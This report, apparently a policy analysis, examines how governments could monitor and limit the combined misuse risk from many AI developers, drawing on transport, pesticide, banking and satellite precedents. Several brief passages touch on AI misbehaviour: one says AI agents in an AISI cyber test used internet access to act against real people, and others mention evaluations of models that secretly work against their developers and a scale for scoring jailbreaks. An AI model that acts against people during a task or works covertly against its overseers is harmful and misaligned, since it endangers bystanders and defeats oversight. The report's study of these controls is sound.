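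The easiest way to exploit a moving baseline is to pick the worst model as the comparison. That model might be one of the developer's own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own systems. If it does, each release makes the company's next one look safer.

A baseline that follows the best current practice would instead push standards up, since one developer's improvement would become the minimum for the others. But developers might keep their best safeguards secret, or argue that a rival's safeguard doesn't suit their product. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. The Forum doesn't say whether that baseline is the best, average or worst current practice.

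### The European transport rule

The transport principle GAMAB, "globally at least as good", might seem to support comparisons with competitors. France has a version of it in law, under the name GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), for trams, metros and similar systems. A new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing level or as comparable systems, taking account of experience and of changes in good practice. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, sets conditions for anyone who wants to prove this by comparison:

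- The comparison system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety flaw.
- State inspectors must accept it as a reference.
- The applicant must identify every gap between current good practice and the standards behind the older system, then close or justify each one.

STRMTG says that being as safe as an unsatisfactory system can't justify opening a new one. A weakly guarded AI model would therefore be a poor reference for judging new models, however many people used it. Few frontier models stay at the frontier for two years anyway.

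STRMTG also restricts what an applicant may count as an improvement. An applicant can't count the road accidents avoided when a new tram line draws people out of cars, which are more dangerous, because counting them would lower the safety of future trams. By the same logic, an AI company shouldn't get credit for attracting users from a rival with worse safeguards. An applicant also may not offset a higher risk of collisions or fires, which can hurt many people at once, with fewer accidents involving single pedestrians. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from offsetting a higher risk of biological attacks with a reduction in fraud.

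The rule applies to each system separately, so it doesn't limit total risk. If a country builds twice as many equally safe tram lines, it can expect roughly twice as many accidents.

Some technologies have no comparable system to be measured against. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that, in such cases, an applicant in automated road transport may carry out a specific safety study. Frontier AI models seem closer to this situation, but van Veen warns that studies of entirely new systems rely mostly on "educated guesses".

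### An absolute ceiling

Comparing total risk with an absolute ceiling would reveal a rise whether it came from weaker safeguards, better models or more attackers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* gives the example of American nuclear regulators, who set a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. But that benchmark applies to each reactor separately. If 100 independent reactors operated exactly at the benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% a year. A ceiling on total AI risk would therefore have to apply to all models together.

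The ceiling should also be a number of harms, not a percentage rise. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the paper generally favors limiting the harm that AI adds.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. In the earlier example of extortion attacks, the monitor's middle estimate was $6.4 million a year, with a range from about $2 million to $22 million. If the ceiling were $10 million, the middle estimate would be below it and the upper end well above. The government would have to decide in advance which figure to compare with the ceiling, or developers would argue for whichever suited them. Companies can also judge the same risk differently when they set their own scales.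 Van Veen describes how the same railway risk can be unacceptable at one organisation and only worth reducing at another.

Even transport engineers are wary of using one number to describe the risk of a whole system. Under European rules, companies need not further reduce the risk of a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe if the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. But STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof unsuitable for a complete transport system because too many factors are involved.

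Developers could also treat any room below the ceiling as permission to take more risk. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how Swiss railway engineers avoid this by using two tests. The first limits the annual risk of death to 1 in 100,000 for a regular passenger and 1 in 10,000 for a train driver, whatever the cost. Under the second, the railway still adopts safety measures whose benefits outweigh their costs when the risk is below those limits.

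A government could prepare different responses for different levels of total risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards and responses that companies specify in advance. A government that applied this approach to total risk might require more testing at the lowest tier and stop new releases at the highest.

For common crimes, a fixed baseline looks more practical than a ceiling, because a monitor can often tell that losses have risen without knowing their exact size. For biological attacks, even a small rise from an unknown starting point could be too much, so the government would do better to set a ceiling with a wide safety margin and use tests of AI capabilities and safeguards to judge whether the risk is approaching it.

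### Pesticides that act in the same way

US pesticide law limits the combined risk from many companies' products. Regulators traditionally examined one chemical and one route of exposure at a time, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002). A 1996 law required the EPA to consider the cumulative effects of substances with a "common mechanism of toxicity" when it sets the maximum residue allowed on food. The EPA's *Cumulative Assessment of Risk from Pesticides* defines such substances as those that cause the same toxic effect through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events. The agency has assessed five such groups, adding up exposure from food, drinking water and the home.

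The combined risk of a group of pesticides must meet the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The law also requires an extra tenfold safety margin to protect infants and children and to allow for incomplete data, unless reliable data support a different margin. Lawyers call the permitted amount of risk a "risk cup", and each use of a pesticide fills part of it.

Two of these ideas would transfer well to AI. A monitor could group models that help with the same kind of attack, instead of adding up every danger. It could also assume a higher risk when a developer provides too little data, which would give developers a reason to provide more.

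The EPA can measure residues on food and test a chemical's toxicity, but there is no agreed unit for how much a model helps an attacker. Risks from two AI models may also overlap because attackers can use one instead of the other. Chemicals raise a similar difficulty. Legal Planet's *The tricky problem of cumulative exposures* (2016) notes that toxicologists know little about how substances change one another's toxicity.

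The biggest known failure is delay. The EPA issued its general guidance more than five years after the 1996 law. For organophosphates, a group of insecticides that can harm the nervous system, it plans to reassess the combined risk only after reviewing each chemical. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell gives one argument against this order and one for it. Some of the chemicals may already exceed the limit by themselves, in which case the group would too. But the individual reviews may eliminate some uses, and the group assessment could then cover those that remain.

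Farmworker and environmental groups petitioned the EPA about organophosphates in November 2021 and sued in June 2025. *EPA Sued for Allowing Nerve-Agent Pesticides on Our Fruit and Vegetables*, a statement from their lawyers at Earthjustice, says the agency had proposed to phase out almost all uses of two of the chemicals by 2024 but never finalised the plan. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Pesticide Action Network North America* (2026) records that the EPA admitted it would not finish reviewing any of the thirteen pesticides at issue by the October 2026 deadline. The court still refused to order faster action, partly because Congress had extended the deadline and a four-year delay was shorter than those it usually found unreasonable. The best open-weight AI models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so an AI monitor that took four years to respond would be too slow to be useful.

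### Debris from satellites

Under American guidelines, the chance that falling debris from a spacecraft causes a casualty should be below 1 in 10,000 for each re-entry. The total risk was small when few satellites came down. If 5,000 satellites re-entered each year, each with a risk at that limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.5 a year, even though every operator had complied.

In 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that satellites from large constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035. SpaceX, which operates the largest constellation, strongly disputed the assumption that pieces of its satellites would survive re-entry, and said they would burn up completely. The estimated total could therefore be alarming or close to zero depending on one physical assumption.

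The satellite example shows how a limit on each AI model's risk can fail to limit the total as the number of models and users grows. But adding up the individual risks works less well for AI. Engineers can test which parts of a satellite survive re-entry and estimate how many people live under its path. A similar estimate for an AI model would have to account for attackers, who look for the model that will help them most.

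### Capital requirements for banks

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer. Banks must fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses, when credit grows unusually fast across the economy. Regulators compare total credit as a share of national income with its long-term trend. When the gap between them is from 2 to 10 percentage points, the suggested buffer is

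2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%, or $1.25 billion for a bank with $100 billion of such assets. Below 2 points the suggested buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%, though national authorities can depart from the guide.

This is the closest precedent for Mehta's proposal to tighten AI safety requirements when capabilities surge across the sector. A regulator can act on the total without proving that any particular bank has been reckless, and banks know the formula in advance.

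The buffer also shows how such a rule can fail. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero by the end of 2024, so having a formula doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. The trend stays high after a long boom, so credit can start growing dangerously again while the gap is still negative. Lending can also move to firms outside the banking rules, much as misuse could move to developers outside a monitor's reach.

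Bank regulators can use regular statistics to measure credit and national income in money. AI has no equivalent measure, and a test can stop showing improvement once most models pass it. Bank regulators can also lower the capital buffer in a crisis and raise it again later, but tightening the rules after an open-weight release doesn't remove the copies people already have.

### Dividing a limit among three developers

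If total risk is above the limit, someone has to decide which developers must reduce their share. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) formalizes a shared "risk budget", but divides it among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. It requires the combined risk to stay within the combined budget, so one part can exceed its share if the others stay far enough below theirs. Applied to companies, this rule would let a careless developer use room that a careful one had left. The method also needs an agreed measure of harm for its setting, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge.

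Suppose that 1,000 attackers use developer A's model, 500 use B's and 100 use C's. Their success rates are 3%, 10% and 20% respectively, for a total of 100 successful attacks. The government sets a limit of 60. Assume for now that attackers don't switch models.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| First come, first served | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
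| Trading | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Common safeguard floor | 30 | 25 | 5 | 60 |

Equal shares seem fair, but C, whose model has the highest success rate, doesn't have to improve anything. Under first come, first served, A keeps its 30 because it released its model first, B gets the remaining 30, and C can't release at all. This would reward developers for rushing to release.

Under a trading system, developers start with equal shares of the permitted risk and can buy and sell them. If preventing one attack costs A $1 million and B $2 million, A could prevent ten more attacks than required and sell B the right to prevent ten fewer. Both could gain, and the total cost would fall from $70 million to $60 million. But the monitor would have to measure each developer's risk accurately enough to support a market, and would need to forbid trading one kind of harm for another, such as fraud for biological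 attacks.

The safeguard floor requires every developer to keep the success rate at or below 5%. A already meets it, while B and C have to improve.

The differences become much larger if attackers switch models. In the worst case, all 1,600 would use the model with the highest success rate. Under equal shares or trading, that model is C, still at 20%, so 320 would succeed. Under first come, first served, it is B, at 6%, so 96 would succeed. With the floor, no more than 80 could succeed. The monitor might notice that C had exceeded its share, but perhaps only after the attacks.

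For misuse, then, a common floor looks like the best way to divide the limit, provided governments can enforce it. But it doesn't cap the total. If the number of attackers doubled and none switched, there would be 120 successes even though every developer complied, so the monitor would still have to tell the government when to raise the floor. An open-weight developer might be able to meet the floor only by releasing a less capable model, since users can remove the safeguards.

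### Who may set the limit

Setting a limit means deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for AI's benefits, which often go to other people. Better measurement can't settle that. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts that developers should not decide it alone and says the final judgement requires public discussion and "appropriate governance structures".

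Countries disagree about acceptable risk even where they have long accident records. Bianco and colleagues report that British regulators set the level of tolerable railway risk, while Swiss law lets railway companies choose the method of assessment. Italy classified a single death as "catastrophic", but a European railway standard classified it as "critical", a lower category. Britain's National Risk Register classifies an event that kills more than 1,000 people as catastrophic. This defines the event's severity, but a limit would also have to specify an acceptable probability.

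Pesticide law offers a reasonable division of labour. Congress chose the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", the EPA turns it into numbers, and people who think the agency has failed can go to court. For AI, an elected legislature could choose the acceptable level of risk, and the monitor could estimate whether total risk exceeds that level. The monitor's experts would advise on what they can measure, but they would have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

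A national legislature has a weaker claim to decide how much risk is acceptable for people abroad than for its own citizens. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack people in a third, who had no vote in either. An international limit would be more legitimate if the countries exposed to the risk had a say in it, but they would have to agree on both the limit and how to measure the risk. A government acting alone could still count the danger from foreign models in its total, but to lower that total it would have to place most of the burden on the developers it can regulate.

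## Which public bodies can obtain the information

To estimate total misuse risk, a monitor would need capability tests with safeguards off, evidence of how well safeguards and file security work, the number of users with reduced restrictions, early access to unreleased models, and misuse records that it can match across companies. No government routinely gets all of this. The European Union has the broadest legal powers to demand it. Britain's AI Security Institute has years of testing experience but depends on companies' consent.

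### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, 2025). These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model.

Frontier developers also send confidential information to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong commentary, describes two kinds of submission. Large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident"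 within 15 days. The security company ObjectSecurity says the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state learns little about misuse from either the quarterly summaries or the incident rules. The summaries concern internal use, so they leave out what customers do. The incident rules mostly concern harm that has already happened, and their definitions are narrow. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks and theft, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. So the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 could fall outside the definition if people directed it throughout. The theft of a model's files counts only if it leads to death or injury, although a monitor would want to know about it the same day.

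Cal OES can combine reports from different companies. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, but the public can't request the reports themselves. According to CalMatters, legislators and the governor can receive the reports, possibly with redactions. Cal OES can also let companies comply with a federal reporting standard instead of reporting to the state.

California has a harder time checking what it receives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law holds companies to their own commitments but "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

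Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices and letting public bodies check the results. But a year after the law passed, they still discuss basic questions about carrying it out, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also say California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The first annual summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the reporting rules have revealed.

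New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. Once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will assess the developers and publish an annual report. This office looks more like a monitor than Cal OES does, because overseeing AI developers is its main job and its parent agency already supervises banks. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists all three laws as building blocks for national rules.

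### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more developers and gives officials more power to investigate. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect its files and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

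The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. The report covers the model's capabilities, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The deadline for a first report on an incident depends on the harm:

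- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's files;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still comply with the Act by other means. The Commission can also demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model or appoint experts to do so. It could therefore check whether a developer's account of its safeguards is true, whereas Cal OES has no comparable power.

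All of these reports go to one office, so its staff can compare companies, but the Act does not require them to estimate the total risk. The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Act protects trade secrets.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. The panel is the closest thing in current law to an independent body that can tell a government to look at a danger. But each alert concerns a particular model, so if twenty releases had each raised the risk slightly, the panel would have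 to pick one and explain why it was a concrete risk.

### The American federal framework

The US government relies on a voluntary framework, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies design a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the benchmark's threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them.

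This could give a monitor an early look at a dangerous model, and the government can compare models from every developer that takes part. But developers can decline to take part, and the order's benchmark covers only cyber capability. Outsiders also can't judge the results. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose details of how the framework operates.

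The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They would slow the process, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

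Companies may also become less willing to consent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing with the government to prove insufficient as companies come to lose more by being transparent. A developer is likely to lose the most from disclosure when its newest model gives it a lead, which is also when a monitor would most want to see the model.

### Britain and China

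The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from many developers, so it can already compare them and publish trends. It has no legal power to make a company cooperate. In October 2026, it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to work with companies and other governments on practices that might later become formal standards. AISI's access has produced much of the best public evidence on capabilities and safeguards, but companies don't have to send it regular reports of misuse, and a developer that felt threatened by the results could stop cooperating.

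China requires generative AI providers to report ordinary misuse, which would be very useful to a monitor. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities, regardless of how many people have been hurt. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials can inspect providers and ask about their training data.

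An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but doesn't prescribe a way to measure them across companies. The existing reports would be a poor measure of misuse risk because Chinese law also restricts political speech, so a rise in reports might mean more cyberattacks or more dissent. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. When someone abroad downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately, the developer has nothing to report.

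### What the regimes leave out

The table compares these arrangements with what a monitor would need.

| Need | California and New York | EU | US federal order | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability with safeguards off | Developer's own account | Developer's report, and the Commission can test | Cyber only, by consent | Tests by consent | Assessments mainly about content |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Developer's own account | Developer's report, and the Commission can test | Outside the benchmark | Tests by consent | Assessments mainly about content |
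| Security of model files | Developer's own account | Developer's report, and notice of serious breaches | Outside the benchmark | By consent | General cybersecurity rules |
| Users with reduced restrictions | No regular count | On request | No | By consent | No regular count |
| Unreleased models | Quarterly summaries in California | Some, mainly before a release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | By consent | Little outside public services |
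| Ordinary misuse | Mostly excluded | Only serious incidents | No | No regular reports | Reports of illegal use |
| Attackers matched across companies | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

The largest gaps are in the last two rows. A developer could ban hundreds of accounts for writing malware without having to report any of them to California or the EU. No regime has a common record of such cases or requires anyone to check whether an attacker banned by one company has moved to another. A monitor would also need the date of each change to a safeguard, but an updated framework or model report may describe a filter only in general terms.

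Some gaps in this information would be easy to fix. The AI Office could ask developers for a quarterly count of accounts with reduced restrictions and for reports of misuse in a common format. California could require companies to report the theft of a model's files even if nobody has been hurt. Even with better rules for developers, public bodies would still learn little about people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

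How quickly the information is released also matters, because the best open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by around five months in cyber ability. If a closed model's safeguard failed in January and the public first learned of it from an annual summary the following January, an open-weight model with similar abilities could have been available since June.

### Evaluators inside companies

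Companies have started to let some outsiders see more than these laws require. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host independent evaluators as part of a wider plan for pacing AI development. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that his company would do the same.

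Earlier evaluators mostly tested finished models from outside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that people inside a company can also examine how it uses and controls its models. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

Anthropic has gone furthest so far. In October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still remove evidence, as it did from METR's report on AI-accelerated research. METR could state its main conclusions freely in that report, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to list what it could not discuss. Anthropic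 said it made the redactions to keep back information that could help other developers move faster.

The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, including their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them. Anthropic is paying Accenture for now. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

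OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because each team gets only the internal resources its assessment needs. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

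These evaluators could help a monitor less than their access suggests. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. GovAI's priorities are similar, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with models that secretly work against their developers. None of this work measures how often customers misuse a model. Accenture's tests of Anthropic's safeguards and SecureBio's evaluations of its models are more relevant.

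Each assessment also covers only one company. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff might notice that one has a safeguard the other lacks. But METR would need permission from both companies to publish a comparison based on their confidential findings, and either might refuse. The developers with the weakest safeguards may also never invite an outside assessor.

### Examiners whom companies can't refuse

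*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would replace invitations with federal oversight. Government agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of AI hazards that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability and penalties.

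The examiners are modelled on those in large banks and nuclear power plants. They would see a company's facilities and models while it was still building them, and test whether its safeguards could prevent theft and misuse. The table compares this with what the companies have set up voluntarily.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The company | The company | The government |
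| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each assessment needs | Full access to facilities and models |
| Subject | Company-wide risk assessments, so far mainly loss of control and automated research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI | Safeguards against theft and misuse, as well as loss of control |
| What the public gets | METR's reports, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions | The hazard scale, with no stated rule for examiners' findings |

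The proposal's advantages for monitoring misuse are that it would cover companies that don't want examiners and that its common scale would make findings from different companies easier to compare. But the proposal doesn't specify who would combine those findings. Ten teams of examiners could each conclude that the company it examined met the required standard while total risk kept rising.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a similar system, comes closer to solving this. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently at each major developer, while separate specialists test the same type of risk at every company. Before a company uses a new model internally, the specialists get 30 days to test a version without safeguards. In the story, they find that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought. The regulator later uses what it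 learned across companies to raise the minimum standard for everyone.

The fictional regulator also checks companies' honesty. Each quarter, a company reports what share of its research is done by AI, and the examiners separately submit their own estimates. A large difference suggests a problem. A monitor could compare reports of misuse the same way. If a company reported 200 banned attackers and its examiners estimated 500, the monitor would investigate before using either number. In the scenario, the public sees only a total for all developers, which protects individual companies but still shows the trend.

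However, having examiners on site doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. In 2023 the Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed that March. It found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

### Who should run a monitor

An industry body could probably start soonest, since its members already hold most of the information and could agree on a common format for misuse records without waiting for a new law. But it would be estimating the danger from its own members' products, and it couldn't compel non-members to take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) says that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging a total compiled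 by those developers.

An independent institute would have less reason to understate the danger, and could build expertise that survives a change of government. It would depend on companies for access unless a law guaranteed it. A government agency can have the legal power to demand access and to penalise a company for lying, but ministers may interfere with its findings.

Dividing the work between two bodies would probably be best. A government agency would collect the information under a legal duty, and an independent institute with guaranteed access to it would make the estimate and publish the trend. A federally funded research centre could fill the second role in the United States. In Europe, the scientific panel could fill it if it had a larger staff and permission to issue alerts about the whole market. This arrangement would be slower than a single agency, and the two bodies might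 disagree in public, but that would at least show how uncertain the estimate was.

A monitor could be captured if its staff came to share the companies' view of what is acceptable, which is more likely if they hope to work for those companies. Few people know enough about frontier AI to do the job, so a monitor would recruit from the same small group as the companies. Since working on the Carnegie report about California's law, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are not improper.

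A similar problem arises when a developer can choose and pay its own evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Taking away the company's choice of evaluator is a stronger protection. American nuclear plants pay for most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees, but they can't hire a more lenient one. American law also bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave that job. In an August 2026 blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes starting with government examiners and adding accredited private ones only once the market for them could resist capture. In September, it and other groups wrote to the US Senate asking for audits to be mandatory and independent.

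A government could hide a rising risk estimate before an election or use examiners to harass a company it disliked. The November proposal would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. That helps only if somebody can enforce the limit, because officials can describe many things as matters of national security. A law could let companies challenge an examiner's demands in court. It could also require the institute to publish its methods and release its estimates on dates fixed in advance, as statistical agencies do, so that everyone would notice a late release. Complete secrecy, as with the American framework, makes interference much harder to detect.

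A database of every model's weaknesses would be extremely valuable to attackers and rival companies. Suppose five developers each keep their own records, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of losing all five sets of records that year is about 3 in a billion. If a monitor with the same 2% chance of a breach keeps copies of all five, the chance of losing them all rises to at least 2%.

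Government evaluators can make serious security mistakes too. During one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests, AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. A government monitor would need such controls before it received a dangerous model.

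The monitor can also avoid collecting most of the secrets. Examiners could inspect models and safeguards on the company's secure computers and send the monitor only scores, dates and short findings. For misuse records, companies could use the coded identifiers described earlier. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts to set out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them. A tester who asks a model questions, for instance, doesn't need a copy of its files. The monitor couldn't re-examine old evidence whenever it liked, so companies would have to preserve their records and let examiners return to them.

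## Rules and orders that governments can impose

If a monitor finds that total risk is too high, a government can respond with anything from a public warning to an order to take a model off the market. These measures stop different parts of the rise in risk and require different information.

| Measure | What it can stop | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Published warning | Some of the damage from attacks, if potential victims prepare in time | What attackers will soon be able to do, and who can defend against it |
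| Safeguard floor | The weakening of safeguards | Which models are above the capability level, and how hard their safeguards are to defeat |
| Action against the least protected model | Attackers switching to that model, and companies citing it to justify weaker safeguards | Which model is weakest, and how much better protected the next one is |
| Approval before release | New dangerous capabilities reaching the public | What the model can do without safeguards, and how high total risk already is |
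| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | A danger that comes to light after release | Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere |

### Published warnings

A warning gives potential victims time to prepare, though it doesn't change any model or safeguard. In June 2026 intelligence agencies said in a joint statement on AI-powered cyberattacks that the "timeline is not years, it is months," as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar timeline in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

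Warnings can fail if officials contradict one another. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. A monitor with a regular schedule and a fixed severity scale would be less likely to cause such confusion.

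### A safeguard floor

A floor limits how far competition can push standards down. In the earlier example of five developers, four block 90% of attackers' attempts and the fifth blocks 40%, so 20% get through. If the government set a floor of 85%, the fifth would have to improve and the others could drop no lower than 85%, so at most 15% would get through. Without a floor, the four careful developers could drop almost to 40% and still keep a promise like OpenAI's to stay more protective than a weaker rival. Nearly 60% of attempts would then get through.

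However, a floor doesn't stop capabilities from growing. If new models doubled the harm from each attempt that got through, letting 15% through would do as much damage as letting 30% through did before. The government would have to raise the floor as models improved.

Regulators would also need an agreed way to measure the strength of a safeguard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria:

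1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily someone could find it.

A regulator could require that skilled testers find no jailbreak above a certain score within, say, 200 hours. But the score depends partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, and those tools include other AI models. As those models improve, the same jailbreak would score lower and a weaker safeguard would pass. To keep the standard from weakening, the regulator would have to fix the list of tools on a certain date.

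### Action against the least protected model

A government could act only against the model with the weakest safeguards. Attackers would lose their easiest option, and other companies could no longer cite that model as a reason to lower their own safeguards.

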